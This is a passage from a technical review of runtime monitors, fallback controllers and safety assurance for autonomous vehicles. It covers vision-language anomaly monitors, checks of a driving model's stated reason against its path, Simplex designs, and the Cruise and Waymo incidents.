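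For cars, the group tested only detection. Given true lists of the objects in each scene, the fast check found 95% of the simulated anomalies with a 7-billion-parameter language model, at a 5% false alarm rate. A version that worked directly from camera images detected 86% at the same false alarm rate. But when the researchers removed from its store all the routes where anomalies appeared, its false alarm rate rose to 57%. A car using that version could raise alarms on almost any street it had not driven before.

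### Faster answers and better questions

Later designs try to shorten the wait. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, which runs its slow models before any alarm. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks places in the camera image that suit a general fallback, such as a vacant road shoulder, and a language model lists kinds of danger, such as being near people. When an alarm occurs, an ordinary path planner already has its destinations, and quick embedding comparisons rule out dangerous places on the way.

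This preparation did not reduce accuracy. On synthetic descriptions of vehicle scenes, FORTRESS correctly classified an average of 90% of descriptions across the safe and dangerous groups, compared with 86% for the best slow model queried on the spot. Its accuracy depended heavily on the embedding model, ranging from 66% to 90% on data from a walking robot. A car would also have to constantly update its list of stopping places, because it drives past them.

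Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, instead made the vision-language model itself faster. Their observer labels short stretches of video as normal or anomalous and would hand control to a fallback when it detects an anomaly. On a powerful desktop graphics card, each answer took 0.485 seconds, about a fiftieth of the time it took before optimisation. In clips from practice material for the British hazard perception test, the observer detected 77% of the hazards but also flagged 47% of the normal stretches, so only 38% of its alarms were correct. Compressing the model further, to four bits per parameter, cut detection to 11%.

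Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 90% detection and 80% correct alarms. They consider the second target met, based on 82.8% correct alarms on still photographs of road damage, but the observer met neither target on video.

A more promising change is to check whether the car is acting properly, since an odd scene may require no reaction. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to predict from the video whether the scene requires the car to continue, slow, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with what the car did, and raises an alarm if, for example, the car moves off when it should wait. This check would suit Waymo's school bus failures and the San Antonio flood.

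This monitor was right on 83.0% of 235 artificially generated clips, compared with 74.5% for the same model judging the video in one step. It detected more of the wrong actions (77% compared with 54%) but also gave more false alarms (12% compared with 7%). The comparison afterwards was correct in 180 of 181 cases, so almost all the monitor's errors came from predicting the required action.

The monitor was worse at catching the errors that matter most, which are failures to react to a real hazard, such as driving over a fire hose in use. In a variant run, it caught only 19 of 40 such failures, compared with 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard. The median answer took 46.9 seconds on a data-centre processor. The researchers had also used the same clips to choose the wording of their instructions, so the monitor may do worse on new scenes.

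### Driving models that give reasons

These monitors add a language model to a car that other software drives. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses a single model to interpret the scene and drive the car. It is a vision-language-action model, like those that control the robot arms in Jadhav and colleagues' tests. It takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short reason for what it will do next, then generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The path depends on the written reason as well as the images.

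NVIDIA's researchers found that earlier training data often contained vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant causes such as sunny weather, or references to events that had not yet happened. Their own training examples tie each driving decision to causes visible at that moment. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and receives higher scores for sound reasons and for paths that match those reasons.

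Planning accuracy improved by up to 12% in difficult cases compared with a version that produced only paths. In closed-loop simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. The complete cycle took 99 milliseconds, and the model also drove on city streets. These gains are relative, so they don't measure how often the model still failed.

Tests on rare events also provide indirect evidence in favour of such models. Poutine, another model that reasons before it plans, won Waymo's 2025 contest for camera-based end-to-end driving. NVIDIA's researchers take this as evidence that reasoning helps in long-tail scenarios, but Poutine also used reinforcement learning, which may explain some of its success. The contest was also an open-loop test on recorded scenes.

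It is less clear that the reasons these models write are the actual basis for their decisions. Oh and Lee found that hiding the cause of an accident changed their models' decisions about as often as hiding something irrelevant. More recent findings are mixed. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) reports that the VLADriveBench study found that reasoning influences the actions of Alpamayo 1.5, a successor to the first model, but not those of another driving model, ORION. Matthew Foutter and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often improved the Alpamayo models' paths while the accompanying reasons stayed the same or got worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better reasoning.

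### Comparing the reason with the path

Yu and colleagues propose testing a car's path against the model's stated reason for it, even if that reason does not fully explain how the model chose the path. If the reason is "change lane left" and the path goes straight on, at least one of them is wrong. The researchers collected 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives.

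A reason is useful for this purpose only if it is sound. The researchers counted a reason as sound if it relied on things visible in the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and connected the two logically. One third of the reasons, 50 in total, failed this test, and 43 of them contained claims that the scene did not support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Reasons for keeping to the lane were sound in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were sound in only 16 of 42.

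Among the 100 sound reasons, 26 did not match the path. Finding these mismatches automatically is difficult because the reasons refer to lanes, while the paths are lists of coordinates. In one example, the reason was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of its lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matched the reason.

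The best monitor therefore adds the car's position relative to the mapped lane. A language model scores the match from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. Yu and colleagues tried four models for this job.

| Scoring model | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
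| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are right, with recall *R*, the share of mismatches detected:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Claude Opus 5.5 had a precision of 21/25 and a recall of 21/26, for an F1 score of 0.82. A simpler monitor that matched fixed phrases to types of movement scored 0.38.

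Alpamayo plans ten times a second, so a monitor that checks every plan has 100 milliseconds per plan. DeepSeek's model could check about one in every 38 plans. Jev, which gives probabilities for fixed answers and writes no text, needed 102 milliseconds, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the matching pairs. Checking every plan may be unnecessary, since successive plans overlap. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the Qwen version's precision from 58% to 88% but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%.

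A mismatch signals danger, but not reliably. People judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%). With Claude Opus 5.5, the monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The better version of SelfOracle, which Yu and colleagues had adapted to the simulator, flagged 3 of the unsafe paths and 16 of the safe ones. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged 7 to 10, depending on the scoring model. Five of those 15 matched their reasons, so even a perfect mismatch check would have missed them.

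The larger gap is that people, not software, had removed the unsound reasons beforehand. This excluded eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the original collection from the results, because they came with unsound reasons. A car on the road would have to handle these cases too.

### One model or two layers

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys where language models could serve in the MAPE-K loop. In monitoring, they can turn unstructured records into usable data and detect anomalies. In analysis and planning, they can reason from written documents or work together in different roles. They can also help build the loop's shared knowledge. AESOP fits this scheme well. Its fast check does the monitoring, its slow model analyses the anomaly and selects a response, and its path planner works out how to carry out that response.

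Alpamayo fits the survey's categories less well. The survey lists vision-language-action models like Alpamayo under execution, but in a car such a model does the driving, which makes it the managed system. People disagree about whether it still needs a managing system above it.

The argument for a single model is that general knowledge is most useful where the software chooses the path. A driving model that recognises traffic lights as cargo can drive on without an alarm, handover or wait. Separate monitors have drawbacks, such as Runwal's false alarms and Adejumo's 47-second answers. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it should prevent. A second language model may also share the first one's blind spots. Runwal's observer and Alpamayo-R1 both build on NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason models, so in a car that combined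 them, both might misread the same scene.

The case for a separate layer is stronger because a driving model's own output does not reveal its most common reasoning error. If the model wrongly places a vehicle ahead, it can write a coherent reason for slowing down and produce a path that matches. Only information from outside that output can expose the mistake. Paths can also contradict sound reasons. The first Alpamayo model was trained to match its paths to its reasons, but a quarter of the sound reasons from its successor still came with a path that did something else. Waymo, whose driving software includes a vision-language model for unusual scenes, keeps a separate validation layer on board.

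That layer does not have to be another large language model. The small Qwen model, given lane positions from a map, detected mismatches better than Claude Opus 5.5 did with raw coordinates (F1 of 0.71 versus 0.61). Using lidar to check that the vehicle named in the reason is there might improve safety more than having a larger model read the same text, and the check could run in milliseconds. Slow language models are better suited to deciding what to do once the car has slowed enough to wait for the answer.

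## Falling back to a simpler controller, a stop or remote help

A fallback is a simpler behaviour or controller that takes over when the managing system can no longer rely on the main software. For example, a car may slow down while a language model interprets an unfamiliar scene. It may also switch to a second controller that keeps driving, stop, or ask a remote person for help. A fallback helps only if it takes over early enough and suits the problem.

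### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and several colleagues developed the standard design, Simplex, in the 1990s. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have a fast sorting program that they cannot prove correct and a slow one that they can. A small proven program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always right, however bad the fast program is.

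Steering and braking commands are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. The switch lets even a poor command through if it passes this test, but rejects the command if there is any doubt.

The states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe make up the recoverable region, *R*. Let *S* be the set of safe states, and let *s*(*x*, *t*) be the state *t* seconds after the simple controller takes over in state *x*. Then

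*R* = {*x* : *s*(*x*, *t*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ 0}

Every Δ seconds, the switch works out Reach(*x*, *u*, Δ), the set of all states the system could enter before the next check if it followed the capable controller's command *u*:

use *u* if Reach(*x*, *u*, Δ) ⊆ *R*; otherwise use the simple controller

Accepted commands and the simple controller both keep the system in *R*, so a system that starts there never leaves. This argument doesn't depend on how the capable controller works, so it suits controllers that are neural networks.

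A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry needs 33.3 metres to stop if its simple controller can only brake, at 6 m/s². If the switch checks ten times a second and the capable controller commands a constant speed, the car will travel 2 metres before the next check, so the switch must reject the command when the lorry is less than 35.3 metres away. If the command is to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will also be going slightly faster by the next check, and the limit rises to 36.4 metres.

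The region is easy to calculate for one braking car but difficult for most other machines. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues find it with a function that is positive in every unsafe state and provably cannot rise above zero while the simple controller is running. Any state where the function is zero or less is therefore recoverable.

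Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states the secondary one can handle.

Sha sets three conditions for such a design. Faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple controller or the switch (protection). The simple controller must always act within its time limit (timeliness) and must work despite every fault the engineers have assumed (fault tolerance).

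### Why driving is a hard case

Whether an aircraft can recover depends mostly on its own speed, height and attitude, which it can measure with several independent sensors. Whether a car can recover also depends on the distance to the lorry ahead, which comes from the perception software. If that software misses the lorry, the switch calculates as if the road were empty and accepts every command until the car hits the lorry. The perception fault has then affected the switch through its input, so the design no longer meets the protection condition.

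Other drivers also make recovery hard to guarantee. If an oncoming car could swerve across the centre line at any moment, hardly any state on a two-lane road would be recoverable. Engineers therefore have to assume some limit on what other drivers will do, and the guarantee no longer holds when someone exceeds it. Braking may also cause a rear-end crash, so even the simplest controller is not safe in every state.

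### A second obstacle detector that engineers can check

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that targets only one fault, in which the driving software fails to detect an obstacle, such as a lorry, or disregards it. The paper reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that had public investigation reports, and concludes that this fault occurred in each. In the design, Baidu's Apollo software drives the car, and a small safety layer beside it looks for obstacles with lidar and without a neural network.

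The lidar sends out a vertical column of beams, and the lowest beam hits the road. The algorithm computes the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring hits. The slope is near zero on a flat road and near 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

The safety layer detects obstacles without classifying them. Bansal and colleagues show that a car can avoid collisions if it can detect which areas are occupied, whatever occupies them. The layer needs the distance to the nearest point of each obstacle, and any overestimate of that distance must stay within a firm limit. An underestimate only makes the car more cautious.

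Because the rule is plain geometry, the group could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at a given distance. Given the specifications of the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, this minimum height was under half a metre anywhere within the lidar's 75-metre range.

The safety layer brakes hard if it finds an obstacle that Apollo has missed and that the car could reach before stopping. It can guarantee a stop only below a certain speed. Let *L* be the worst-case reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *D* the distance within which detection is certain, less a small margin. The stopping-distance formula from the fog example then gives the highest safe speed, *v*:

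*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

In the group's simulator, with *L* = 0.01 seconds and *a* = 7.5 m/s², the safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. This implies a *D* of only 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. Its 32 beams spread apart with distance, so they are certain to detect the back of a car only when it is fairly close.

The group tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, with 7,565 recorded sightings of obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automated comparison confirmed 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by eye and found no missed obstacles. They attributed 153 to badly drawn labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two.

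This is a very good result, but the sample is effectively smaller than 7,565 sightings because the same vehicles appear in frame after frame. All ten split detections, for example, were of one vehicle. Even 7,565 independent sightings would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a miss rate above about 1 in 2,500.

In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of objects. These runs had the same outcomes as braking from the first moment when the car was below the safe speed, but more collisions when it was above it. The safety layer's calculations took up to 48 milliseconds instead of the assumed 10, but correcting for this lowers the safe speed only to 17.4 m/s.

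The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes a pedestrian stepping into the road. The proof applies to separating obstacles from the ground, not to the later steps that group points and filter out noise. Haze cuts the lidar's range by a factor of about 10, and dense fog by about 100. In haze, the simulated car would have to stay below about 12 m/s (27 mph). In dense fog, its lidar would reach only 1 metre, but the lowest beam meets the road at 3.9 metres, so the method would not work without extra sensors lower down.

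Within those limits, the safety layer would probably have stopped a car in front of the wall with a road printed on it, a test that four learned systems failed in *Fail2Drive*. It would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, even though that is one of the four crashes in the group's review. The layer acts only on objects that the main software has missed, and Uber's software had detected the woman as an object but predicted her path wrongly.

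Bansal and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car and the safety layer brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving into other traffic could be worse and the layer cannot compare the two.

### Checking the rest of the journey

Collision checks also do nothing about a car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, add the car's task to the switching rule. (Runtime assurance is the general name for designs like Simplex.) Before the car carries out a high-level command, their monitor predicts the next few steps. It accepts the command only if every predicted state belongs to two sets at once:

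*A*(acceptable) = *S*(platform) ∩ *S*(mission)

*S*(platform) contains the states in which the car is far enough from other vehicles and the edge of the road. *S*(mission) contains the states from which it can still pass its required checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and reach its goal on its remaining fuel. After a rejection, the fallback controller keeps to the lane and slows down.

Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a simple highway simulator, where they made the planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted zones or waste time. They ran each method 108 times.

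| Method | Missions completed | Faults detected | Restricted-zone violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simplex with collision checks | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 0.29 |
| Mission rules and collision checks, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 0.15 |

The margin of error for completed missions is 8 or 9 percentage points. Simplex could not detect any of these faults because it had no information about checkpoints or zones. Its score confirms that a car can avoid collisions and still fail at its task, but it is not evidence that Simplex does badly at the job it was built for.

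Of the two monitors with mission rules, the one that checked only the present state detected 41% of the faults but did not raise the completion rate, because it often intervened too late. The new monitor raised the rate by looking ahead. It completed 52% of missions when it predicted one step, 72% with four steps and only 73% with eight.

In separate runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands. This error rate didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of steps predicted. The completion rates in these runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each is based on very few runs.

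In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri examined, the fallback controller had taken over but could not rescue the mission. Twenty-four involved a failure of basic driving safety, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Missed or late detection contributed to only nine. A better alarm would therefore have helped less than a fallback that could do more than slow down in its lane.

A closed freeway lane fits the definition of a restricted zone well, but the monitor got the zones' locations from the simulator. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at least partly because they had not recognised the closures, and a rule against entering restricted zones cannot keep a car out of a closure it has not recognised.

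### Where to stop and whom to ask

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its last resort is a minimal risk condition. This is the stable state, usually a stop, that a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue safely. The term comes from J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A level 4 vehicle must reach this condition by itself, while a level 3 vehicle may depend on a person to take over.

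The law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition sets no minimum standard for how safe the final state must be. Smith thinks a car that stops in a busy lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3.

Engineers have to choose whether the car stops on the spot or pulls over. Stopping on the spot requires very little of the software but leaves the car in traffic. Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but it means driving further with software that the managing system may have just flagged as unreliable.

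Remote assistance can help with that choice. People are much better than software at understanding strange scenes, but the car needs a working connection, an assistant who is free and enough time for an answer.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi slowed slightly just before it hit her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped (Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the investigation). It hit her at 18.6 mph. The car then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

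Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was (Carrier Management, 2024). The software classified the frontal impact as a side collision, and its response to a side collision was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

The car pulled over as a safety measure, and Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that it dragged the woman while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Leaving the traffic lane would have been sensible after a minor scrape along the side, but once the car had run someone over, its first stop was the best state available and any further movement could only add to the harm. Choosing the right fallback required a diagnosis from software that had just lost track of a person, which is the kind of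 dependence Sha's protection condition is meant to prevent.

Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the first impact, but Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that it had several possible ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian. He adds that her legs were partly in view of one of the car's cameras while it dragged her.

One remedy is a rule that requires less diagnosis. Koopman suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car could have waited for remote confirmation before moving. Because the software can lose track of the pedestrian, as it did here, the rule would have to cover any collision that might involve a person. The car would also have to get confirmation before it moves, since it takes only a few seconds to cover 20 feet at that speed. Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging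 almost at once, but too late to stop it. Cruise's own crisis team worked it out only early the next morning.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise later ceased operations.

### Waiting for an answer in a power outage

Two years later, Waymo's cars blocked streets across the same city while they waited for remote confirmation. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But some cars asked remote assistance to confirm that they could go, and stood still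 until they got an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave the state's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Traffic signals began to go dark at noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Nine minutes earlier, the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, had texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit (2026)).

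Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more when they could not proceed without help. Waymo says this total includes some stops in ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently confusing stops with cars, but its count of at least 63 retrievals matches Waymo's percentage.

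The authority reports that at least three Waymo cars also hindered emergency services and that one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

### Why the queue grew

Waymo told city supervisors that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its entire fleet (CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*). The fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the outage. A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times, but an outage makes many of them request help at once.

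Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 cars share ten assistants, who each need a minute per request. Together the assistants can answer ten requests a minute. If each car asks for help once per hour of driving, about seven requests arrive each minute and no car waits long. Now suppose that during an outage each car asks three times as often, once per 20 minutes of driving. The assistants can then keep only 200 cars moving, because 200 moving cars make ten requests a minute. The other half of the fleet is stopped in the queue, where each car waits about 20 minutes.

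Stopped cars also delay each other. Smith observed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so remote assistants may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats every request as a separate problem.

In Sha's terms, the design failed on timeliness. Waymo's cars waited until an assistant had dealt with their request, whereas the AESOP planner allows only a fixed time for an answer. A car that stops at an intersection for ten seconds is harmless, and one that stops for ten minutes is a nuisance, but hundreds of cars stopped for that long can block fire engines.

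A lost connection may have contributed to the delays. CBS News reported that cellular service failed and cars lost contact with the company, while Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection. They would have needed enough kerb space for all of them, and the Cruise crash is a reason to be wary of moving a car that has uncertain information about its surroundings. But a dark traffic light is a much better understood problem than a collision, so a car that has had no response for 30 seconds could reasonably cross when the way is clear, or turn off and park.

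### Changing the rule for the whole fleet

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. A Waymo director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to send these requests. This amounts to a managing system for the fleet. It monitors the total number of requests, which no single car can observe, and changes a rule in every car in the region at once. It also removes a human check, which is worthwhile if assistants nearly always confirmed what the car had planned to do.

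The correction deals with power outages, but other events can overload a fleet. On 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, Waymo cars were again part of the gridlock. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that Lurie attributed much of the disruption to them in a letter to the state. He also cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff did not work as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. Lurie wants the state to require a working override and proof that the cars can handle large incidents.

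Koopman had called for similar proof after the December outage, with an earthquake as the test case (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wanted regulators to require backup remote operations. Extra remote assistants would have shortened the queue in December. But an earthquake could also cut the mobile network and block the streets that retrieval crews use. Each car would then have to find a place to stop without help, while hundreds of others on the roads tried to do the same.

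## Showing that self-adaptive software is safe

A managing system can make a car more dangerous even if it catches most failures, because its own interventions carry risks. Let *p* be the chance that the driving software fails dangerously at a given moment, *m* the share of those failures that the managing system misses or handles badly, *a* its false alarm rate, and *h* the chance that a needless intervention causes a crash. The risk with the managing system is then

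*R* = *pm* + (1 − *p*)*ah*

Suppose, using invented values, that the risk without the managing system (*p*) is 1 in 100,000. The system misses 20% of failures (*m*) and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of intervening needlessly (*a*), and 1 in 100 needless interventions causes a crash (*h*). The risk with the system, *R* = *pm* + *ah*, is then 1.2 in 100,000, so the car is 20% more dangerous than before, although the system prevents four-fifths of the failures. If only 1 in 1,000 needless interventions caused a crash, *R* would fall to 0.3 in 100,000.

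Engineers normally collect evidence for such numbers by testing one fixed version of the software before releasing it. This works poorly if the software changes itself. A managing system with five settings for each of ten parameters can put a car into nearly 10 million configurations, and testers can try only a small share of them. The managing system may also contain errors, and *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) lists that system's software among the sources of uncertainty in a robot. Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed 186 studies of computer-controlled machines and concluded that uncertainty also arises during operation, so after releasing a machine, engineers have to continue showing that it is safe.

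### Recalculating the risk during a journey

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVE, a managing system that recalculates the chance of failure as conditions change. Engineers first divide the world into situations, using the attributes that define the operating limits. In the paper's example, a ship records the density of each of two types of vessel (none, low or high) and the time to the nearest possible collision (short or long), which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. Engineers add a list of known failures to these situations.

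From test data they estimate δ(*s*, *s*′), the probability that situation *s′* follows situation *s*. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chance of a failure within *n* steps comes from working backwards:

*P*ₙ(*s*) = Σ δ(*s*, *s*′) *P*ₙ₋₁(*s*′)

Here *P* is always 1 for a failure, and *P*₀ is 0 for every other situation. SAVE uses PRISM, a program that checks such models against stated limits.

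Suppose a car's model has only two situations, light and heavy traffic. The risks in this example are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic short. At each step, a car in light traffic has a 90% chance of staying there and a 10% chance of entering heavy traffic. A car in heavy traffic has a 50% chance of returning to light traffic, a 49% chance of staying in heavy traffic and a 1% chance of crashing. Starting in light traffic, the car has a 0.24% chance of crashing within three steps. If new data raise the crash probability in heavy traffic to 5% and lower the probability of staying there to 45%, the three-step risk rises to 1.2%.

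If the limit is 0.5%, SAVE has to change the model. It scores each situation by how far the risk from there exceeds the limit, blocks the situation with the worst score, and recalculates. It repeats this until the model meets every limit or SAVE has blocked the maximum number of situations. To block a situation, SAVE deletes all the ways out of it in the model, including those that lead to failure. On the ship, this corresponds to an emergency stop. In the car example, blocking heavy traffic cuts the calculated risk to zero.

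The group tested SAVE on a simplified model of a ship among other vessels. They created 20 variants by randomly changing the transition probabilities, and in each one a ship with a fixed controller violated at least one limit. SAVE removed the violations in 14 variants by blocking at most four situations. In the other six, it found no solution that blocked four or fewer.

These limits were very loose. The chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations had to stay below 95%, so a ship could meet the limit with a 5.8% risk in each one. Vázquez and colleagues note that all six unsolved variants had severe violations, with scores above 0.04. But at least three of the solved variants did too, so severity alone does not explain why the six went unsolved. The test is good evidence that the method can restore a limit inside its own model, but much weaker evidence that it would work on ships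 at sea.

### What the guarantee assumes

In the car example, the calculated risk falls to zero only because the model assigns no risk to stopping. The car has a 27% chance of entering heavy traffic within three steps. If stopping there carries a 4% chance of a rear-end crash, the true risk is 1.1%, only slightly below the 1.2% without SAVE. Vázquez and colleagues plan to implement the emergency stop in later work.

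SAVE also assumes that new situations fit its existing categories. The surprises in the study did fit. For example, a vessel that travels faster than expected still counts as one of the two vessel types, with a short or long time to collision, and only the probabilities change. A cluster of drifting containers would fit neither type. The software might leave it out or treat it as an ordinary vessel, and in both cases the result would be wrong even though the calculation was exact.

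For a car, the attributes might be the kind of road, the weather and the density of traffic. None of these can represent a police officer's hand signal, so if an officer were directing traffic at an intersection, SAVE would calculate the risk as if it were an ordinary intersection. Engineers could add an attribute for hand signals, but only if they thought of it. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of situations. Ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 situations and, if any situation can follow any other, about 3.5 billion transition probabilities.

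The software needs data to correct those probabilities, and data on failures takes the longest to collect. Suppose tests of the invented car recorded 10 crashes in 1,000 steps of heavy traffic, and the true crash rate then rises from 1% to 5%. After 20 more steps and one more crash, the combined estimate is 11 in 1,020, which is still about 1.1%. Software that gave recent data more weight would raise its estimate sooner, but on the basis of a single crash.

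### Checking each change before making it

RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, extends the MAPE-K loop to stop bad adaptations before they take effect. Its MAPLE-K loop adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning and execution. According to *Search-Based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues, 2025), this step verifies that a planned adaptation meets all the safety requirements.

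In the fog example, such a check could compare the proposed speed cap of 33 mph with the space needed to avoid an oncoming car on a narrow road, and reject the cap as too high. But it would approve the cap for a wet road if it used the same wrong braking rate as the planner. The check therefore needs some independent information, such as a separate measurement of the road's grip. Engineers also have to decide what happens after a rejection, because rejecting a change leaves the car in the configuration that caused the alarm.

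Developers also need to test whether the loop adapts when it should. Nylænder and colleagues built a tool, WPgen, that searches for such cases for ships and underwater vehicles that follow a list of waypoints. It shifts the waypoints, simulates the voyage and looks for small shifts that disturb the vessel's path badly. The size of a shift is the combined distance between the new waypoints *w* and the originals *o*:

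*D* = √(Σ ‖*wᵢ* − *oᵢ*‖²)

The disturbance is the length of each leg the vessel actually travels, divided by the distance between the original waypoints, and added up over all legs:

*U* = Σ (length travelled on leg *i*) / ‖*oᵢ*₊₁ − *oᵢ*‖

The search looks for sets of waypoints that give a low *D* and a high *U*. It starts with ten sets and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones, for 10,000 simulated voyages in all. The group compared three versions of WPgen with a random search on a tanker and two underwater vehicles, running each method 30 times per vessel. How well WPgen did depended on the vessel.

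A weakness of the measure *U* is that a shift that stretches a leg from 1,000 to 1,300 metres raises that leg's score by 30%, even if the vessel follows the new route perfectly. Keeping *D* low limits this effect, but engineers would still need to inspect the high-scoring voyages before concluding that an adaptation is needed.

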